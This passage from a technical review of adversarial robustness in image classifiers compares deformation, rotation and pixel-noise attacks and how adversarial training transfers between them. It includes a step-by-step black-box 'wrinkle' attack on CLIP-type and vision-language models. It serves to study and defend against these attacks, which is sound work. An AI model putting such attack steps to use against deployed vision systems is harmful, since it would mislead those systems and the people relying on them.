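These figures aren't attack success rates, because the model answered only 61.7% of the questions correctly before the shifts, and the shifts corrected almost as many answers (618) as they made wrong (694). Larger models in the study were more accurate but no more stable. ADef can also correct a mistake. In one of the printed MNIST examples, MNIST-B mislabelled the original digit but labelled the deformed version correctly.

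Gains and losses of this kind cancel out in an average. *SmoothShift* (2026) finds that LLaVA-1.5, another vision-language model, keeps a fairly stable accuracy when ordinary pictures are shifted, though individual answers could still change often. *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?* (2026) compares the internal descriptions that four image encoders, the parts of such models that process the picture, produce before and after a rotation. The descriptions stay similar up to about 30° and diverge at larger angles. These averages give little information about the exceptions an attacker looks for.

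The experiment closest to a test of ADef on current models comes from Hu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *When Surfaces Lie*, who made pictures look as if someone had printed them on wrinkled paper or cloth. Their attack works as follows:

1. Generate an imaginary height map with large, medium and small wrinkles.
2. Move each pixel according to the slope of the map at that point, and fill in colours by bilinear interpolation.
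3. Brighten or darken each part of the picture according to its height.
4. Measure how confident the model still is in the true label, and use a genetic algorithm, which combines and randomly alters the best settings so far, to choose new wrinkles.

The search needs only the model's outputs and tries at most 350 versions of each picture. Hu and colleagues used 300 photographs from 30 categories to attack four CLIP-type models, which classify a picture by matching it to written labels. The table compares the wrinkle attack with ITA, an earlier attack that changes the lighting.

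| Model | Clean accuracy | With wrinkles | With ITA |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 | 97% | 43% | 46% |
| Meta-CLIP ViT-L/14 | 98% | 58% | 64% |
| EVA-CLIP ViT-G/14 | 98% | 66% | 84% |
| OpenAI CLIP ViT-L/14 | 93% | 42% | 51% |

The same pictures also misled vision-language models with matching image encoders. GPT-4 judged the answers, and LLaVA-1.5's score for correct answers fell from 68% to 45%, while OpenFlamingo's fell from 45% to 14%.

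It is unclear how much of this is due to movement. The attack's settings let it darken parts of a picture to 40% of their original brightness, and ITA did nearly as much damage to three of the four models by changing the lighting. The wrinkles are also noticeable. GPT-4o rated the originals 3.65 for naturalness on average and the wrinkled pictures between 2.29 and 2.72.

These lower rates also don't show that CLIP-type models resist deformations better than Inception-v3 did. A few hundred blind attempts within one family of wrinkles are a much weaker search than ADef's, which uses gradients and can move every pixel separately. The tests do show that undefended models of the newer kinds still misclassify deformed images, but they don't establish a success rate anywhere near 99%.

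### From the success rates to the claim

Written out in full, the step from the high success rate to the claim that training on one class of adversarial examples might not suffice needs four premises:

1. For almost every picture that an undefended network labels correctly, some small deformation changes the label.
2. A person would still give the deformed picture its original label.
3. These deformations lie outside the perturbation sets that developers use when they train networks against pixel noise.
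4. A network that has learned to resist pixel noise is still open to deformations.

The first premise is well supported for the nine networks that ADef and stAdv attacked, but less well supported for newer ones. The second is safe to assume for most photographs but less certain for handwritten digits. The third holds for the typical deformation, which changes some pixel values by far more than the usual limits on noise allow. Since pixel noise also fools undefended networks, these three premises are enough to conclude that such networks are vulnerable to different types of attack.

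The conclusion about training also needs the fourth premise. If PGD and ADef each fool an undefended network on 99% of pictures, adversarial training with PGD might reduce both rates to 5%, or it might reduce PGD's to 5% and ADef's only to 95%. The initial 99% is the same in both cases, so it gives no reason to expect one rather than the other.

Either outcome is plausible. In the formula $d = |f|/(n\,w\,s)$, the distance $d$ that edge pixels have to move depends on $w$, the network's sensitivity to pixel values. If training against noise makes $w$ ten times smaller and leaves the score gap $|f|$ unchanged, a deformation that needed 0.6 pixels now needs 6, and ADef fails although the network never saw a deformation in training. But if $|f|$ also becomes ten times smaller, the required distance stays at 0.6 pixels. The network might also learn to ignore pixel changes within its training noise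 budget but still react to the larger changes that a deformation causes at an edge.

Only an experiment on trained networks can supply the missing premise. A researcher would train two copies of one network, the first in the ordinary way and the second against PGD, and check that the second resists PGD. The researcher would then attack both with deformations of the same maximum size, computed separately for each network. Reusing the undefended network's deformations would be too weak a test of the defended one, because adversarial examples often transfer poorly to a defended target.

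The fourth premise would hold for that dataset and training method if ADef still fooled the second network on most pictures. If ADef failed, the researchers would have to try other searches, with more starting points and without gradients, before they could credit the training. Alaifari and colleagues made the basic comparison only on MNIST, where ADef's success rates on the PGD-trained networks were 6.67% and 20.35%. They wrote that ImageNet tests were needed for a more conclusive result.

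## Does training against one kind of attack protect against another?

Alaifari and colleagues used MNIST to test whether a network trained to resist pixel noise is still vulnerable to deformations, and whether one trained to resist deformations is still vulnerable to pixel noise. They trained fresh copies of MNIST-A and MNIST-B, some against PGD and some against ADef, and attacked every copy with both methods. They ran PGD for 40 steps of 0.01 with a maximum perturbation of 0.3, and ADef with its usual settings and 3-pixel limit.

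| Trained against | Network | ADef's success rate | PGD's success rate | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | MNIST-A | 6.67% | 5.81% | 98.36% |
| PGD | MNIST-B | 20.35% | 5.84% | 98.74% |
| ADef | MNIST-A | 54.16% | 100.00% | 98.95% |
| ADef | MNIST-B | 45.07% | 100.00% | 98.79% |

The ADef-trained networks support the claim, since PGD fooled them on every image they had classified correctly. Other networks, which do resist the deformations or rotations they were trained on, are just as vulnerable to noise. The latter are stronger evidence, because ADef still fooled the ADef-trained networks about half the time, which could mean that those networks had learned little from their training.

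The PGD-trained networks support the claim only weakly. On MNIST-A, ADef's success rate fell from 99.85% to 6.67%, less than a percentage point above PGD's own rate, so if this network counts as robust to PGD, it should probably count as robust to ADef too. On MNIST-B the protection was incomplete. Out of 1,000 correctly classified images, ADef fooled about 995 before the training and 204 after it, while PGD fooled 58 after it. This supports the claim that training against noise "might not" suffice, but contradicts the stronger reading that it leaves a network about as exposed to deformations as before. Alaifari and colleagues looked at the full distribution of displacement sizes and judged that, of the four trained networks, only the PGD-trained MNIST-A was "truly robust" to ADef.

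Even that judgement may be too generous, because ADef follows gradients, and training against PGD on MNIST can hide them.

### Measuring what carries over

To say how much protection carries over from one attack to another, one needs two comparisons. An undefended network shows how much accuracy is left without any training, and a network trained on the test attack shows roughly how much training can achieve. Let $u$ be the undefended network's robust accuracy under the test attack, $b$ that of the network trained on the same attack, and $a$ that of the network trained on something else. The share of the protection that carries over is then

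$$\text{share} = \frac{a-u}{b-u}.$$

A share near 0 means no transfer, a share between 0 and 1 means partial transfer, and a negative share means the training did harm.

Suppose that under one attack, an undefended network has an accuracy of 5%, a network trained on that attack has 65%, and a network trained on a different attack has 20%. Training on the different attack gains 15 percentage points, and training on the attack itself gains 60, so the share is 15/60, or a quarter. If the last network had an accuracy of 2%, the share would be −3/60, or −5%.

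The measure is only useful when $b$ is reasonably high, which it isn't for ADef on MNIST. Under ADef, MNIST-A has a robust accuracy of 91.8% when trained on PGD and 45.4% when trained on ADef. The share is about 2, meaning that PGD training protected against ADef about twice as well as ADef training did, mostly because the ADef training went badly.

### stAdv against defended networks

Xiao and colleagues tested stAdv on networks with three defences against pixel noise: training on FGSM examples, training on PGD examples, and ensemble adversarial training, which uses examples computed on other networks. The training budget was 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10. For comparison, they ran FGSM and C&W, which uses optimisation to find a small change to the pixel values. The table gives the range of success rates across the defences.

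| Networks | FGSM | C&W | stAdv |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three MNIST networks | 1.5–9.0% | 0.9–4.6% | 28.1–50.2% |
| ResNet32 (CIFAR-10) | 10.0–22.8% | 10.3–21.4% | 36.9–49.2% |
| Wide ResNet34 (CIFAR-10) | 4.7–14.9% | 7.6–13.9% | 29.6–31.7% |

stAdv had the highest rate against every defended network. The gap is widest on MNIST, where both noise attacks stayed below 10%. Xiao and colleagues state the same limit for CIFAR-10 too, but eight of the twelve noise figures there are 10% or more.

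It is unclear which networks they computed the examples on. They write that they generated examples "in the white-box setting" and then tested the defences against these samples, which could mean that they attacked each defended network directly, or that they attacked the undefended networks and reused those examples. Reuse seems more likely. Mądry and colleagues had found that networks trained on FGSM examples with a large budget had no robustness to an attack with many steps. C&W is such an attack, yet here it fooled the FGSM-trained MNIST networks less than 5% of the time, which would be surprising if it had used those networks' own gradients.

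If Xiao and colleagues did reuse the examples, a direct attack would probably have succeeded more often, which would make 28% to 50% a low estimate of the weakness. The drop from nearly 100% also couldn't be credited to the training alone, because examples become less effective when transferred to a second network, even an undefended one. Separating the two effects would require testing the examples on a second undefended network as a control. Whether or not the examples were reused, training against noise left a considerable weakness to stAdv.

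The third MNIST network of Xiao and colleagues has the same layers as MNIST-B. When networks with this design were trained against PGD, stAdv fooled them 28.13% of the time and ADef did so 20.35% of the time. The attacks had different goals and limits, but two separate groups found a similar weakness in the same design.

The only ImageNet example is a photograph of a cinema. An ordinary Inception-v3 labelled the attacked versions "missile". A publicly available, adversarially trained Inception-v3 labelled the FGSM and C&W versions correctly, but still labelled the deformed version "missile".

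### Rotations and shifts

The grid search doesn't need gradients, because it tries all 775 combinations of rotations and shifts. Engstrom and colleagues ran it on networks trained against $\ell_\infty$ noise, following Mądry and colleagues. The table gives robust accuracy.

| Attack | MNIST, undefended | MNIST, noise-trained | CIFAR-10, undefended | CIFAR-10, noise-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
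| None | 99.31% | 98.65% | 92.62% | 80.21% |
| Shifts on the grid | 89.80% | 34.13% | 66.17% | 59.02% |
| Rotations on the grid | 70.98% | 72.03% | 24.71% | 20.98% |
| Both on the grid | 26.02% | 1.20% | 2.80% | 6.02% |

On MNIST, noise training made the network more vulnerable to combined rotations and shifts. Under the worst combination, the undefended network still classified about a quarter of the digits correctly, while the noise-trained network classified almost none. The difference came from the shifts, since the two networks were about equally accurate under rotations alone, but under shifts alone accuracy was 89.80% for the undefended network and 34.13% for the noise-trained one.

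On CIFAR-10, training against noise had almost no effect on robustness to shifts and rotations. Accuracy under the attack rose from 2.80% to 6.02%, but the attack still succeeded on 92.5% of the pictures the network had classified correctly, down from 97.0%. Accuracy under shifts or rotations alone was lower after the training because the noise-trained network has a lower clean accuracy. Shifts succeeded on 28.6% of the correctly classified pictures before the training and 26.4% after it, and rotations on 73.3% before and 73.8% after. Engstrom and colleagues describe robustness to noise and robustness to shifts and rotations as "largely orthogonal".

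They also ran their gradient search on the same networks, and it would have led to the wrong conclusion on both datasets:

| Search | MNIST, undefended | MNIST, noise-trained | CIFAR-10, undefended | CIFAR-10, noise-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By gradient | 79.84% | 81.23% | 62.69% | 33.24% |
| Worst of 10 draws | 73.32% | 51.18% | 20.13% | 19.38% |
| On the grid | 26.02% | 1.20% | 2.80% | 6.02% |

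The grid shows that noise training does serious harm on MNIST and helps slightly on CIFAR-10, whereas gradients alone suggest that it helps slightly on MNIST and does serious harm on CIFAR-10. Even ten blind guesses were enough to reveal the harm on MNIST. I am therefore a little suspicious of any claim about transfer that rests on one gradient attack, including ADef's 6.67%.

Tramèr and Boneh repeated the experiment with other networks. On MNIST, the undefended network's accuracy under the worst rotation and shift was already 0.0%, so noise training could not lower it. After noise training it was about 0.2%. On CIFAR-10, noise training with a budget of 4/255 raised accuracy under rotations and shifts from 5.9% to about 9%, much as in the earlier experiment.

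In the opposite direction, networks trained on rotations and shifts kept an accuracy of 94.6% on MNIST and about 83% on CIFAR-10 under the attack they had trained on, but scored 0.0% on both datasets under $\ell_\infty$ noise. These networks had clearly learned to resist spatial changes, so weak training can't explain their failure against noise, though it might explain that of the ADef-trained networks.

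### Deformations of photographs

Laidlaw and colleagues trained a separate ResNet-50 against each of several attacks and tested every network against all of them. On CIFAR-10 the noise budgets were 8/255 in the $\ell_\infty$ norm and 1 in the $\ell_2$ norm. TRADES is a variant of adversarial training that also penalises a network for giving different outputs for a clean picture and its attacked version. The figures are robust accuracies in percent.

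| Trained against | Clean | ℓ∞ noise | ℓ2 noise | stAdv | Recolouring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 94.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| ℓ∞ noise | 86.8 | 49.0 | 19.2 | 4.8 | 54.5 |
| ℓ∞ noise, with TRADES | 84.9 | 52.5 | 23.3 | 9.2 | 60.6 |
| ℓ2 noise | 85.0 | 39.5 | 47.8 | 7.8 | 53.5 |
| stAdv | 86.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 53.9 | 5.1 |
| Recolouring | 93.4 | 8.5 | 3.9 | 0.0 | 65.0 |

These results support the claim much better than the MNIST results do. stAdv fooled the three networks trained against noise on 89% to 95% of the pictures they had classified correctly, although all three had become substantially more robust to noise. The network trained against stAdv had almost no robustness to noise.

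Unlike deformation, recolouring changes pixel values without moving anything. Training against noise protected the networks against recolouring nearly as well as training on recolouring itself. So adversarial training can carry over well to a new attack that changes the picture in a similar way.

Alaifari and colleagues had asked for tests on ImageNet. Laidlaw and colleagues ran one on ImageNet-100, which has 100 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. They used the medium budgets from their study of human observers, at which the attacks are about equally visible.

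| Trained against | Clean | ℓ∞ noise | ℓ2 noise | stAdv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 89.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| ℓ∞ noise | 81.7 | 55.7 | 3.7 | 4.6 |
| ℓ2 noise | 75.3 | 46.1 | 41.0 | 22.8 |
| stAdv | 77.1 | 2.6 | 1.2 | 65.3 |

The $\ell_\infty$-trained network again had almost no defence against stAdv, which succeeded 94% of the time. Training on $\ell_2$ noise lowered the success rate to 70%. One possible reason is that an $\ell_2$ budget allows large changes to a few pixels, like those a deformation makes at an edge, whereas $\ell_\infty$ training uses only small changes to each pixel. But the $\ell_2$ training may simply have been stronger. It reduced clean accuracy more, and on CIFAR-10, where the clean accuracies were similar, the $\ell_2$-trained network had only a small advantage.

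### ImageNet-UA

*Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) introduces a benchmark for testing networks against attacks they weren't trained on. The results here come from the version of the paper with six test attacks. Only one of the six, Elastic, moves pixels. The others are $\ell_1$ noise, changes to the compressed JPEG form of the picture, and artificial fog, snow and striped patterns.

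Elastic adapts stAdv to larger images and strictly limits how far each pixel can move. The attacker chooses a displacement for each pixel, with horizontal and vertical components of at most $\varepsilon$, the budget. A Gaussian filter with a standard deviation of about 3 pixels smooths these displacements before the attack applies them. The optimiser searches for displacements that make the network give a randomly chosen wrong label.

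A single budget can make transfer look better or worse than it is, so Kang and colleagues tested each attack at six. Their score adds up a network's accuracies at these budgets and compares the sum with the best results of networks trained on that attack:

$$\text{UAR} = 100 \times \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{6} \text{accuracy at budget } \varepsilon_k}{\sum_{k=1}^{6} \text{best accuracy from training on this attack, at } \varepsilon_k}.$$

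A score of 100 means that the network does as well against an attack as networks trained against that attack. An undefended network usually scores above zero, because attacks with the smallest budgets fool it only some of the time. An ordinary ResNet-50 scored 24.9 against the Elastic attack.

Kang and colleagues adversarially trained 48 networks. The table shows some that they trained against $\ell_\infty$ noise on ImageNet-100, with the noise budget in units of 1/255.

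| Training budget | Clean accuracy | Score against ℓ∞ noise | Average score on the six test attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| 1 | 86.2% | 46.4 | 30.7 |
| 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| 8 | 79.8% | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| 16 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |

Up to a budget of 4, resistance to noise and resistance to the other attacks rose together. Above that, resistance to noise kept rising until the last increase in budget, while average resistance to the other attacks fell. A developer who tested only against noise would have chosen a budget of 16 and lost some protection against the other attacks. All the trained networks still did better on average than the undefended one, so the protection transferred partially and shrank with excessive training, but training did not cause the kind of harm seen with the MNIST shifts.

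The average alone is a weak measure of robustness to deformations, since Elastic contributes only a sixth of it. Kang and colleagues report that training on $\ell_2$ noise substantially improved scores on Elastic and every other test attack except fog. The best of these networks averaged 50.7, compared with 42.3 for the best $\ell_\infty$-trained one. Networks trained on a given test attack could score above 80 on it.

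The gain against Elastic depended on the perturbation budget. One network with strong $\ell_2$ training seemed to resist small Elastic deformations well, but tests with large ones showed that its robustness hadn't carried over. Differences in budget may also explain part of the disagreement between experiments, because very slight deformations can fall inside or close to the perturbation set that the network trained on, while larger ones don't.

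Like Laidlaw and colleagues' results, these show that $\ell_2$ training carries over better than $\ell_\infty$ training. But the two benchmarks aren't directly comparable, because the Elastic attack has to make the classifier output a randomly chosen wrong label, and its scores combine results from mild and severe budgets.

### From one kind of noise to another

Training against one kind of attack can fail to protect against another even when neither deforms the image. Tramèr and Boneh trained MNIST networks, each on noise in a single norm, and attacked each network with noise in all three norms. The budgets were 0.3 for $\ell_\infty$, 10 for $\ell_1$ and 2 for $\ell_2$. The figures are robust accuracies in percent.

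| Trained against | ℓ∞ noise | ℓ1 noise | ℓ2 noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.0 | 12.4 | 8.5 |
| ℓ∞ noise | 91.1 | 12.1 | 11.3 |
| ℓ1 noise | 0.0 | 78.5 | 50.6 |
| ℓ2 noise | 0.4 | 68.0 | 71.8 |

Training on $\ell_1$ noise gave good protection against $\ell_2$ noise, and vice versa, but neither protected against $\ell_\infty$ noise. Training on $\ell_\infty$ noise protected against no other kind of attack.

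Tramèr and Boneh found this last failure only because they used several attacks for each norm. In the $\ell_2$ norm, the gradient-free Boundary Attack, which uses only the network's decisions, reduced the $\ell_\infty$-trained network's accuracy to 14.0%. PGD in the same norm left it at 78.1%, which by itself would have looked like excellent transfer. For $\ell_1$ noise, their best gradient attack left accuracy at 66.9%, and a gradient-free one left it at 15.0%.

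The cause was gradient masking. The network's first layer had learned filters that respond only when a pixel value rises above 0.3 or 0.7. Most pixels in an MNIST image are black, with a value of 0, so noise of at most 0.3 can't activate these filters. An $\ell_1$ or $\ell_2$ attack can change a few pixels by more than that, but the filters' gradient is zero below the threshold, so the attack can't use it to find which pixels to change.

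On CIFAR-10 the protection carried over further, but how far depended on which noise the network was trained on. A network trained on $\ell_1$ noise scored 53.4% under $\ell_\infty$ noise, compared with 71.0% for the network trained on $\ell_\infty$ noise. The $\ell_\infty$-trained network scored only 16.4% under $\ell_1$ noise, compared with 66.2% for the $\ell_1$-trained one.

### No transfer, partial transfer and harm

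The share defined earlier separates the outcomes of these experiments fairly clearly. For the harmful case, its calculation uses the 97.32% that Engstrom and colleagues reached on the grid by training an MNIST network on rotations and shifts.

| Dataset | Trained against | Tested with | Share carried over |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | ℓ∞ noise | Rotations and shifts (Engstrom and colleagues) | −35% |
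| MNIST | Rotations and shifts | ℓ∞ noise | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Rotations and shifts | ℓ∞ noise | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | stAdv | ℓ∞ noise | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞ noise | Rotations and shifts (Tramèr and Boneh) | 4% |
| ImageNet-100 | stAdv | ℓ∞ noise | 5% |
| ImageNet-100 | ℓ∞ noise | stAdv | 7% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞ noise | stAdv | 9% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2 noise | stAdv | 14% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞ noise | ℓ1 noise | 25% |
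| ImageNet-100 | ℓ2 noise | stAdv | 35% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ1 noise | ℓ∞ noise | 75% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞ noise | Recolouring | 84% |

Training against changes in pixel position gives very little protection against changes in pixel value, and vice versa, with $\ell_2$ training on ImageNet-100 as the main exception. Training on spatial changes adds the least resistance to noise. The exact percentages are only a rough guide because they depend on the attack budgets, and a stronger attack could lower any of the accuracies used to calculate them. Training against noise increased vulnerability to shifts in only one pair of MNIST networks, so this can happen but may not be typical.

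### Pretrained networks

Most of these networks have old designs and started from random weights. Developers today often start from a network pretrained on a large collection of images, then train it further. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) tests how this affects robustness to changes the network didn't see in training. It covers 40 pretrained networks, six datasets, two forms of adversarial training and three ways of updating the weights, for a total of 1,440 combinations. All the adversarial training used $\ell_\infty$ noise with a budget of 4/255. The tests also included $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ noise and common corruptions such as blur and snow.

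The choice of starting network mattered a great deal, even though all the networks were trained against the same attack. Convolutional networks pretrained on large labelled datasets often did best, despite the growing popularity of transformers. TRADES did better overall than ordinary adversarial training, especially in large networks. When computing power was scarce, starting from an adversarially trained network helped most.

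So how well protection carries over depends on more than the pair of attacks, and the shares for older ResNets may not hold for a modern pretrained network. The benchmark doesn't measure those shares for deformations, because its only smooth distortions are the elastic ones among the common corruptions, which are random rather than chosen by an attacker.

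## How well does training on deformations protect against deformations?

Training MNIST networks on ADef's deformations protected them against ADef less well than training them on PGD's pixel noise did. ADef fooled the two ADef-trained networks on 54% and 45% of the digits they had classified correctly, but the two PGD-trained networks on 7% and 20%. Alaifari and colleagues call this remarkable but don't explain it.

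ADef supplies poor training examples, misses deformations that would fool the PGD-trained networks, or both. The ADef-trained networks are certainly vulnerable, because ADef found deformations of at most 3 pixels that fool them on about half of the digits. The PGD-trained networks may be weaker than they look, because the evidence for their strength is that attacks on them failed.

### Training examples from the decision boundary

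ADef stops as soon as the label changes. At that point the correct label and a wrong one are nearly tied, so the network gives the correct label a probability of about 0.5. The usual training loss is minus the logarithm of that probability, which is 0.69 here. PGD runs all 40 steps and keeps raising the loss even after the label changes. If it pushes the probability down to 0.01, the loss reaches 4.6. Adversarial training is supposed to use the highest loss in the perturbation set, and PGD comes much closer to finding it.

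Suppose a deformation of 0.8 pixels makes the network classify a certain 4 as a 9. The network then trains on that deformation, but not on a 3-pixel deformation of the same digit. After the update, the decision boundary may lie at 0.9 pixels, and ADef's next example will go slightly past it. Repeating this could push the boundary outwards, and training did roughly halve ADef's success rate, but it may have ended too early. This explanation is an inference, because Alaifari and colleagues didn't train on a version of ADef that continues further past the boundary. They could have tested it easily by using a larger overshoot.

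The training examples could also have been too strong. The 3-pixel limit determines which attacks count as successes, but the algorithm doesn't enforce it. As the network improves, ADef needs larger deformations to fool it, and a 4 deformed far enough becomes a 9. Training on such digits with their old labels would make the network less accurate. But the ADef-trained networks' accuracies on clean images are within 0.12 percentage points of the undefended networks', so this probably did little harm.

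### Threshold filters

Gradient masking could explain why the PGD-trained networks look so strong. Tramèr and Boneh traced it to first-layer filters that respond only to pixel values above a threshold. Each of these filters has a single large weight, so it looks at one pixel at a time. A network that Mądry and colleagues had trained contained three of them, approximately

$$0.6\max(x-0.3,\,0), \qquad 1.34\max(x-0.3,\,0), \qquad 0.86\max(x-0.7,\,0),$$

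where $x$ is the pixel's value. MNIST-A follows the design of Mądry and colleagues too, so PGD training may well have given it similar filters.

A sharp edge between the background (value 0) and the ink (value 1) shows what such a filter does to ADef. The background pixel beside the edge has an arrow pointing into the ink, and the neighboring ink pixel has an arrow pointing into the background. The table gives the output of the middle filter.

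| Length of the arrow | Background pixel: value | Background pixel: output | Ink pixel: value | Ink pixel: output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.94 |
| 0.2 pixels | 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.67 |
| 0.4 pixels | 0.4 | 0.13 | 0.6 | 0.40 |
| 0.6 pixels | 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.4 | 0.13 |

ADef calculates its arrows from the slope of the output at length zero. For the ink pixel, the output falls immediately, so the slope shows that an arrow there would have an effect. For the background pixel, the output is flat at first, so the formula predicts no effect, although an arrow of 0.6 pixels would raise the output to 0.40. With this filter, ADef can therefore find arrows that thin a stroke but not arrows that thicken it.

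The filter is also a real defence, because arrows of up to 0.3 pixels on the background pixel don't change its output. So it can protect the network against short movements while hiding the network's weakness to longer ones.

Tramèr and Boneh demonstrated this masking only for $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ noise, so applying it to ADef is an inference. When they plotted the loss around two digits, it rose in sharp steps, and the gradient-free attacks succeeded in a direction at right angles to the one PGD had explored. Masking probably hinders ADef less than it hinders the gradient-based noise attacks, because many MNIST strokes have grey edges, where the filters may already be active, and the many weak filters still pass on some gradient.

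Simple shifts give another reason to doubt the 6.67% for MNIST-A. Shifting a whole digit by up to 3 pixels is a deformation within ADef's limit, and in the experiments of Engstrom and colleagues, shifts alone fooled a noise-trained MNIST network on 65% of the digits it had classified correctly. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because that network had a different design and 12 of the 25 shifts tested were diagonal movements longer than 3 pixels. But if MNIST-A is anything like that network, ADef missed most of the digits that a simple shift would have made the network misclassify. Testing the 13 shorter shifts on MNIST-A would take very little time.

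### Gradient search over rotations

On the same noise-trained network, accuracy was 81.23% under a gradient search over rotations and shifts, but 1.20% under the grid search. Much of the gradient search's failure must have a cause other than threshold filters, because it also missed most of the errors on the undefended network.

Engstrom and colleagues attribute the failure of the gradient-based attack to the many low peaks in the loss. Suppose the loss has a peak of 0.3 at an angle of 5° and a peak of 4 at 21°, and the label changes only when the loss exceeds 0.7. A search that starts at 0° climbs to 5° and stays there, because every small step away lowers the loss. The attack fails even though the gradient was correct at every step.

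They suspect that the small number of parameters makes this worse. A search over one angle and two shifts has few directions in which to escape a low peak, whereas ADef can adjust 1,568 numbers on an MNIST digit. ADef's success rate of more than 99% on undefended networks suggests that low peaks rarely stop it. The gap between 81.23% and 1.20% therefore shows how misleading a gradient search can be on a noise-trained network, but is only indirect evidence about ADef.

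### Weak attacks that work in training

Training on deformations from a gradient search can protect a network well, even though the search misses many deformations that would fool it. In *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness*, Yang, Wang and Heinze-Deml (2019) trained a CIFAR-10 network on rotations and shifts from a gradient search of only five steps. The grid search lowered this network's accuracy from 91.83% to 69.74%, while a network with ordinary training kept only 9.52%. The five-step search was nearly useless as an attack on the finished network, lowering its accuracy only to 89.87%.

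Part of this benefit may come from the random starting points. Even if the search makes no progress, the network still trains on a rotated image, and training on random rotations and shifts alone gave 58.29%.

Xia and Li (2020), in *Improving Resistance to Adversarial Deformations by Regularizing Gradients*, trained on deformations that give each pixel its own displacement, as in ADef. They used seven gradient steps within a fixed budget. This raised CIFAR-10 accuracy under a 20-step version of the attack from 10.5% to 66.3%.

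So following gradients doesn't by itself ruin the training. Both searches use a fixed number of steps and don't stop at the decision boundary, so ADef's early stop is the likelier explanation for the weakness of the ADef-trained networks. Masking is then the likelier explanation for at least part of the PGD-trained networks' apparent strength. Neither experiment used ADef or MNIST, so this remains an inference. The most direct test would be to run a gradient-free search for deformations on all four MNIST networks.

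### Worst-of-10 training

For rotations and shifts, Engstrom and colleagues avoided gradients altogether. Each time a picture comes up in training, their method does the following:

1. Draw ten random combinations of a rotation and a shift from the range that the attacker may use.
2. Apply each combination to the picture and compute the network's loss on the result.
3. Update the weights on the version with the highest loss, using the correct label.

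The method takes about six times as long as ordinary training. Searching the whole grid at every step would multiply the training time by about 775.

The table gives the accuracy remaining after the grid search. "Wider range" means the network trained on rotations of up to 40° and somewhat longer shifts, while the attack's rotation limit stayed at 30°.

| Training | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
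| Ordinary | 26.02% | 2.80% | 31.42% |
| One random rotation and shift | 95.79% | 58.90% | 32.90% |
| Worst of 10 | 97.32% | 69.17% | 52.76% |
| Worst of 10, wider range | 97.88% | 71.15% | 50.23% |

On MNIST and CIFAR-10, training on random rotations and shifts provides most of the protection. On ImageNet, it raises accuracy under attack by only 1.5 percentage points and lowers clean accuracy by 10 points. Worst-of-10 training on ImageNet raises accuracy under attack by 21 points and leaves clean accuracy almost unchanged at 76.14%. After worst-of-10 training with the standard range, the attack still succeeded on 2.2% of correctly classified pictures on MNIST, 24.3% on CIFAR-10 and 30.7% on ImageNet.

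Engstrom and colleagues expect that a more reliable way of finding the worst combination would improve the training further. Just drawing more combinations doesn't seem to help much. When Yang and colleagues doubled the draws from 10 to 20 on CIFAR-10, accuracy on the grid rose by 0.2 points with one version of their method and 0.9 with another.

The protection can also depend on incidental details, such as how the empty corners of a rotated image are filled. Engstrom and colleagues normally filled them with black. A CIFAR-10 network they trained on random rotations and shifts with black corners had 59.87% accuracy when the attack also left black corners, but 40.55% when the attack filled the corners with a mirror image of the picture's edge. A network trained on mirrored corners had 53.95% accuracy on mirrored corners and 41.46% on black ones. Some of what these networks had learned therefore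 concerned the corners rather than the rotated object. Alternating between the two fillings in training gave more than 50% accuracy on each.

### Voting

A network that fails at the worst angle often succeeds at nearby angles. Engstrom and colleagues used this to build a defence that needs no new training. The system makes several copies of the input picture, rotates each by a random angle of up to 15° and shifts it by up to 5% of its width. The network labels each copy, and the system outputs the most common label.

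| Network | Grid accuracy without voting | Grid accuracy with voting |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary training | 26.02% | 18.80% |
| MNIST, worst of 10 | 97.32% | 96.95% |
| MNIST, worst of 10, wider range | 97.88% | 98.47% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 2.82% | 7.85% |
| CIFAR-10, worst of 10 | 69.17% | 77.33% |
| CIFAR-10, worst of 10, wider range | 71.15% | 81.52% |
| ImageNet, ordinary training | 31.42% | 40.21% |
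| ImageNet, worst of 10 | 52.76% | 56.45% |
| ImageNet, worst of 10, wider range | 50.23% | 56.23% |

Voting raises accuracy for every network on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet but lowers it for two of the three MNIST networks. If the attacker has turned the picture by 30°, some of the copies used in the vote end up at 45°, which is further than any picture in the training data was turned. This may be why, after worst-of-10 training, the networks with the wider training range gained more from voting than those with the standard range.

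Voting requires a network that classifies pictures correctly under most rotations. On clean CIFAR-10 pictures, voting lowered the ordinarily trained network's accuracy from 92.62% to 80.37%, because the system itself rotated the pictures. After worst-of-10 training with the wider range, voting raised clean accuracy from 91.00% to 93.40%.

### Penalising a change of answer

Worst-of-10 training asks only that the network give the rotated picture the right label. Yang and colleagues also asked it to give the rotated picture $x'$ nearly the same probabilities as the original $x$. One of their methods adds a penalty to the training loss:

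$$L(f(x'), y) + \lambda\, D_{KL}\big(f(x'),\, f(x)\big).$$

$D_{KL}$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when two lists of probabilities are the same and grows as they differ more. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the penalty counts.

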